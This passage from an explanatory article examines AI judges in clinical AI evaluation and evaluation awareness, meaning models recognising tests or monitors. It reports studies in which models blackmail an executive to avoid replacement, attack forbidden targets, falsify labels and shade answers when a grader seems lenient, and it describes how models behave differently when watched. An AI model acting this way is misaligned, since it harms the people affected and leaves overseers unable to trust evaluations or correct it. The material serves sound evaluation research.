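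If the physicians' standard is right, some of the 24.7 points must have come from fewer false alarms. In one review set of 120 answers, split evenly between the prompts, most physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. If that rate held for the whole study, at most 13.4% of the ordinary prompt's answers were unsafe, so the new prompt could have reduced unsafe answers by at most 13.4 points. The other 11 points would come from safe answers that the judge flagged more often with the ordinary prompt. This limit is rough because it is based on about eight unsafe answers and the set was not a random sample.

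The new prompt did change what the models wrote. Afrasyab included a control prompt, similar to a placebo pass, that had the same section headings but no instruction to hold back. The control prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction lowered it by a further 14.8. The rate rose to 79.8% when the prompt kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer, so the judge was not just favoring responses with those headings.

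The main outcome could not detect excessive caution, because a model that refuses to diagnose anyone is never overconfident. On 330 cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another AI judge produced these figures, and no clinician has checked them.

Afrasyab also avoided verification bias in one part of the study. The first two review sets depended on the main judge's labels and contained too few unsafe answers to show what the judge missed. For a third set, Afrasyab chose 72 answers by the type of question and prompt, without looking at any judge's verdict. The main judge flagged all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but left only 55% of the safe ones unflagged. With only six unsafe answers, the true detection rate could be as low as 61%.

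### How a judge becomes part of the treatment

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss what happens when developers act on a judge's scores. Their article is a perspective, which means that it argues for a position and reports no new trial. The argument concerns any team that uses a judge to choose between versions of a system:

1. Clinicians write criteria for a good medical note, and a judge learns to apply them. The criteria do not mention follow-up instructions.
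2. The team writes several prompts for its scribe and produces a batch of notes with each.
3. The judge scores the notes, and the team keeps the prompt with the highest score.
4. If a prompt gains points for accuracy or style but loses follow-up instructions, the judge registers only the gain.
5. The winning prompt goes into use, and patients' notes now lack instructions because of how the judge scored them.

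By the last step, the judge has influenced the care it was supposed to measure. An invented example shows how far its score can diverge from the quality of the notes, if each faulty note has only one kind of error:

| Prompt | Notes with errors the judge detects | Notes with omissions it misses | Judge's score | Notes without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| New | 4% | 20% | 96% | 76% |

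The team would choose the new prompt and report a 6-point improvement, even though the share of good notes fell by 4 points. Using the same judge to compare the team's scribe with a competitor's would also be unfair, because only the team's scribe had been selected using that judge's scores.

AI judges may miss omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a companion study by Fox's team in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They also describe a model that was trained on a score adding up points for separate criteria and learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. On physician-written criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

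Chance also inflates the winning prompt's score, even if the judge has no blind spot. If 20 equally good prompts each have a true score of 80% and the judge scores a separate batch of 100 notes for each, the highest score will be about 87% on average.

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between a judge that only informs people, one that shapes or selects outputs, and one that supplies training labels or rewards. Even a judge that only decides which notes a clinician reads belongs in the second group. Clinicians then find errors mostly in the notes the judge flagged, as in the audit of failures.

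### Do the proposed safeguards solve it?

*Random review of unflagged cases* is the most direct remedy for verification bias, and Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend it even when a judge agrees well with clinicians overall. The sample has to be large if serious errors are rare. If 2% of the approved notes contain a missed error, a review of 100 notes has a 13% chance of finding none, and reviewers need about 150 notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one note in a thousand contains an error, they need about 3,000 for the same chance. Reviewers also need the transcript of the consultation, since they can't tell from the note alone that an instruction is missing.

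Assessors who are blind to the study arm also need to be blind to the judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Blinding may be imperfect. Physicians in Afrasyab's study were not told which prompt had produced an answer, but the new prompt's section headings probably revealed it. Blinding also cannot make reviewers agree on a standard. In one audit cited in the perspective, three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI's warnings were meaningful.

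*A locked judge* has the same model, instructions, criteria and settings throughout a comparison. The results from Fox and colleagues strongly support locking, because an edit to the judge's instructions could easily look like a change in the scribe. But locking a judge doesn't remove its blind spots. In the example of the two prompts, a locked judge would produce the same misleading 6-point gain every time.

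*A sealed test set* contains cases that nobody used to develop or choose the system. It removes the inflation from picking the best of 20 prompts, since the winning prompt would fall back to about 80% on new notes. If the judge that steered the system also scores the sealed set, the judge's blind spots still affect the results, so the assessors have to be independent too. The set also stops being sealed once developers use its results to make further changes. Public tests such as SWE-bench Verified have a similar weakness, because their answers can end up in a model's training data.

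These safeguards address different errors, and a team that chooses versions by a judge's score probably needs all of them. The case for them is still mostly theoretical. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their specific requirements as proposals that need testing for feasibility and benefit, and they note that 19 of their 66 references are preprints. One of the two lead researchers co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI.

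A trial could test the effect of selection by comparing three versions of a scribe: one with the current prompt, one with the new prompt the judge scored highest, and one with a new prompt picked at random from the same candidates. Blinded clinicians would review notes from all three. The difference between the two new prompts would measure what the judge's choice added, and the difference between the random prompt and the current one would measure the effect of writing new prompts without selection. Ideally the trial would repeat this with several batches of candidates, because a single random pick could be unusually good or bad. Detecting a fall from 80% to 76% in the share of good notes would take about 1,700 notes for each version. At ten minutes a note, clinicians would need about 850 hours to review all three versions, which helps explain why developers use AI judges.

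## AI models that recognise a test or a monitor

An AI judge can influence a system between tests, because developers keep the versions that score well. A model can also behave differently during a test if its input contains signs that it is being tested, such as an unlikely scenario or a tool response that looks fake. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test.

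Recognising a test is different from recognising a monitor, because companies also monitor real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes monitoring of all customer sessions in which Astra uses tools. A test may also include a message that nobody is watching. The two kinds of cue can still overlap. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a notice that a monitor was present also made trained models more likely to call the episode a test.

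### How this differs from the observer effect in people

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) takes its name from the observer effect, but disclaims any likeness to human awareness. Doctors may search more carefully for polyps when an observer is in the room, and a model may break fewer rules when its prompt mentions a test, so in both cases the evaluation may not predict ordinary behaviour. Evaluators can study the effect in models without claiming anything about what a model feels, because its output depends on its input text and what it learned in training.

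Some experiments are easier with AI models than with people. Logging can't affect a model's behaviour if it leaves no trace in the input or the test environment. Evaluators can also run the same scenario hundreds of times each with and without a monitoring notice, and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

A promise that nobody is watching is less useful. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that people who are told this may doubt it or suspect a test. It could also make a model suspect a test, since users rarely write such a thing in ordinary work.

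### Can models tell tests from real work?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. One of their methods is to give a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and added another, in which a model reads two transcripts and picks the one more likely to be a test.

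The real transcripts came from staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The researchers summarised the staff's tasks and reran them in a simulated environment. Most of the Claude models they tested picked the simulated transcript less than half the time, worse than guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked it 62% of the time. Part of that success could reflect writing style, because Opus was comparing its own simulated work with real work by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

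The models were more accurate when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness caused by an unrealistic environment and awareness caused by the task itself. Better simulation can fix a fake-looking tool response, but it can't make a rare, sensitive request look like everyday work. Awareness caused by the task is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in real use, because it should be equally strong there.

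A model that correctly identifies a test when asked may not have recognised it while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises this objection to methods that ask the model directly. The question also introduces the idea of a test.

### How often models mention a test

Evaluators can instead search a model's reasoning and answers for mentions of a test, usually with another model's help. The rates vary widely between evaluations:

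| Evaluation | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, simulated safety research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with reasoning |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with reasoning |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research, six test environments | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |

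The last four rows come from Astra's system card, which reports tests by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception and sabotage. Astra's rate ranges from 9.6% to 50.6%, so a single figure for a model is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and settings. A model may also mention that it could be in a test without concluding that it is. Souly and colleagues counted even hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real.

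A low rate of test awareness may mean only that the evaluators saw less of it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the UK study, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. The test software can also hide awareness. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refused or suspected a test. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for all attempts as well as for the last one, where awareness was generally lower.

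Different methods can disagree about whether awareness has risen or fallen between models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos, but data from the testing tool Petri indicated the opposite. Anthropic considered the Petri result wrong.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness significantly more often than earlier models. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 did so less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, though it is unclear why.

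A model that mentions being tested less often is not necessarily less aware of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes this awareness in Mythos 5 as "not always verbalized". For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, an early version of the model audited expenses under a prompt that did not mention grading. The model noticed that it might count a receipt twice and planned in its written reasoning to note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient". The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. Most of the transcripts in this analysis came from runs that monitoring systems had flagged as concerning, so they cannot show how common such cases are.

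### Runs that sort themselves

The connection between what a model states and what it does is easy to misread. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which.

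The model stated that the scenario was real in 107 of 500 runs (21.4%) and that it was a test in 324 (64.8%). It reached neither conclusion in the other 69 (13.8%). It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

The gap of 49 percentage points is not the effect of believing the scenario is real. Nobody assigned the runs to a conclusion, and whatever led a run to conclude "real" may also have made blackmail more likely. For example, some runs might dwell on the threat in the emails while others step back and consider the whole situation. This invented example has 1,000 runs:

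| Kind of run | Concludes "real" | Concludes "test" | Blackmail rate, whatever the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the threat | 180 runs, 108 with blackmail | 20 runs, 12 with blackmail | 60% |
| Steps back | 20 runs, 1 with blackmail | 780 runs, 39 with blackmail | 5% |
| All runs | 200 runs, 54.5% with blackmail | 800 runs, 6.4% with blackmail | |

The gap in the invented example is 48 points, almost the same as in the study, even though the model's conclusion about whether the scenario is real has no effect on blackmail. If the model concluded in every run that the scenario was real, there would still be 160 cases of blackmail in 1,000 runs. Belief may well have affected Claude Opus 4's behaviour, but the two published rates are not enough to calculate the size of the effect.

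Anthropic gives a different caveat, that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour. Anthropic also suggests that tests may underestimate misbehaviour in realistic settings, since the model misbehaved more when it said the scenario was real. That is possible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements.

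The study also compares runs with and without the notice, and the researchers controlled whether the notice appeared. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's plans. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail. If the prompts were otherwise the same, the notice reduced blackmail by at least 56 percentage points. The reduction is the effect of the whole notice, which raised the possibility of a test and also gave the model something else to think through before acting.

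### Leaving out the runs that mention a test

Some researchers check their results by removing runs in which the model mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. Of the 15 models, 11 mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition. The researchers removed 2.7% of the runs with cues in the user's message and 0.9% of those with cues in the tool's output. This shrank no model's gap between the two by more than 0.002, but a large change was unlikely with so few runs removed.

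OpenAI used the same check to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Both models wrote a new final turn for each earlier conversation, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53% (interval roughly 30% to 69%, treating the flags as independent). On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%.

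Removing runs in this way can add bias, just as adjusting for staff intervention can in the earlier example of distressed patients. Astra may mention a test mostly on unusual tasks, and removing those runs would then change the mix of tasks in the comparison. The check also keeps runs in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

A simple calculation gives a rough upper limit on the effect of stated awareness. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of its runs, or about 5,200. Suppose awareness prevented all serious misbehaviour in those runs, and that Astra would otherwise have misbehaved in them at Sol's average rate of 0.135%. Without that awareness, Astra would have had 7 more flags, and its total would still have been 44% lower than Sol's. Stated awareness therefore probably explains little of the difference, though unstated awareness could explain more.

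In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned a test in over 40% of the samples from Apollo's environments, and Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning to check whether Sol was equally aware of being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

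A similar dispute concerns a test in which OpenAI placed a forbidden target beside very difficult hacking problems. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never attacked it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra probably recognised the test, because it reasoned about grading in at least half of its runs. OpenAI says that most of this reasoning was about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, and that Sol also reasoned about the planted target. Awareness alone therefore did not stop Sol from attacking, but it may still have influenced Astra.

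Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. When UK AISI tested Astra in simulated security exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. When the system card appeared, the institute had not determined whether this was the case.

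In capability tests, evaluators can sometimes rerun the affected tasks. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and discusses evaluation awareness in that benchmark in a separate post. It found 11 more problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran them with the leaked answers blocked, the system still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

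### Experiments that assign the cue

To measure the effect of a cue, evaluators have to control which runs receive it. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, compared ordinary prompts with prompts that began with a sentence describing them as part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The added sentence made models mention a test more often and greatly reduced the measured bias. Runs in which the model mentioned a test also showed less bias than other runs, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the study did not control which runs those were.

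*Value Leakage* argues that the original bias was unlikely to have come from the model silently recognising a test, because the sentence would then have had no effect. This argument is weaker if the model recognised the test in only some runs, because the sentence could still have changed its behaviour in the others.

Telling a model that a prompt will test its behaviour may also act as an instruction to behave well, and instructions can have large effects. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, attacks on outside targets fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the task description ruled out internet access more explicitly. If a monitoring notice also restates a rule, the experiment mixes the effect of mentioning monitoring with the effect of restating the rule.

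With a further assumption, evaluators can use an assigned notice to estimate the effect of the model's conclusion. Suppose they tell a random half of the runs that the scenario is real and the other half that it is a test. In the first group, 30% conclude that it is a test and 20% misbehave. In the second, 80% conclude that it is a test and 10% misbehave. The notice changed the conclusion in 50% of runs and misbehaviour in 10%, so the estimated effect is

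10% / 50% = 20 percentage points

This estimate applies only to the runs whose conclusion the notice changed. It assumes that the notice affects behaviour only through the conclusion, and that it never pushes a run towards the opposite conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues made a similar assumption when they studied AI advice to a judge. A notice that also works as an instruction violates the first assumption, because it affects behaviour directly.

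### Changing the model's internal activity

In *steering*, researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as being in a test, and strengthen or weaken it while the model works. The prompt stays the same, so the model has no added sentence to treat as an instruction.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become more aware of tests during the later stages of training. Steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". These were mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, the background instructions a developer gives a model. Results on other evaluations changed little.

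*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The researchers steered awareness of tests and sensitivity to monitoring separately, and one of the monitoring conditions had the highest misalignment score of the six they compared. The effects of steering also vary between developers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that three open models responded differently to it.

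Steering may change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test. If so, suppressing that pattern also removes a suspicion the model would have with real users, and the increase in misbehaviour under steering would not predict its behaviour in real use. Steering also affected Opus 4.6's unstated awareness less than its stated awareness, so a small change in behaviour does not prove that awareness has little effect on behaviour.

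Researchers could use a sham version here too, applying a random pattern of the same strength to see whether misbehaviour rises by a similar amount. If it does, the increase is more likely to come from disrupting the model than from reducing its awareness.

### Unequal notices in a comparison of two models

Suppose a company tests its own model, A, in software that announces that a monitor reads every action, and tests a rival, B, in software with no such notice. In this invented example, the figures are the share of runs with misbehaviour:

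| | No notice | Monitoring notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 8% |
| Model B | 15% | 12% |

The company observes 8% for A and 15% for B, so its own model looks 7 points better. A is 5 points worse than B when neither arm has the notice but 4 points better when both do, because A responds more strongly to the notice.

Giving both models the same monitoring notice makes the comparison fair, but the ranking still depends on whether both models get the notice or neither does. Evaluators should use the condition that matches real use. If customers' sessions will be monitored but the model's input will not mention this, the test should not mention it either.

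Randomizing the notice is better when real use will vary or nobody knows how much the notice matters. Evaluators run both models with and without the notice, covering all four combinations. In this example, they would need about 450 runs of each combination for an 80% chance of detecting that the notice affects model A more than model B. This is feasible for many software tests, though long tasks can be expensive. Adding a third version, with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the notice, would separate the effect of mentioning a monitor from the effect of adding text.

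Evaluators who only need a record can use *unobtrusive logging* and leave out the notice. Souly et al. reconstructed their colleagues' coding sessions from logged requests to the model. Evaluators should still check tool descriptions, file names and error messages for signs of a test. They also need to give both models equally realistic tools, since a clumsy simulation of one product could act as a cue in only one arm.

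Deployment records can help evaluators check whether test behaviour resembles real behaviour. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. This difference cannot be attributed to the replay alone, because the original sessions came from several models. OpenAI considers another check more informative, in which GPT-5.6 Sol compared each of Astra's replays with the original session. It mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

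A better comparison would use Astra's own sessions from real use, matched by task. Even then, the records would contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that safety evaluators most often have to simulate.
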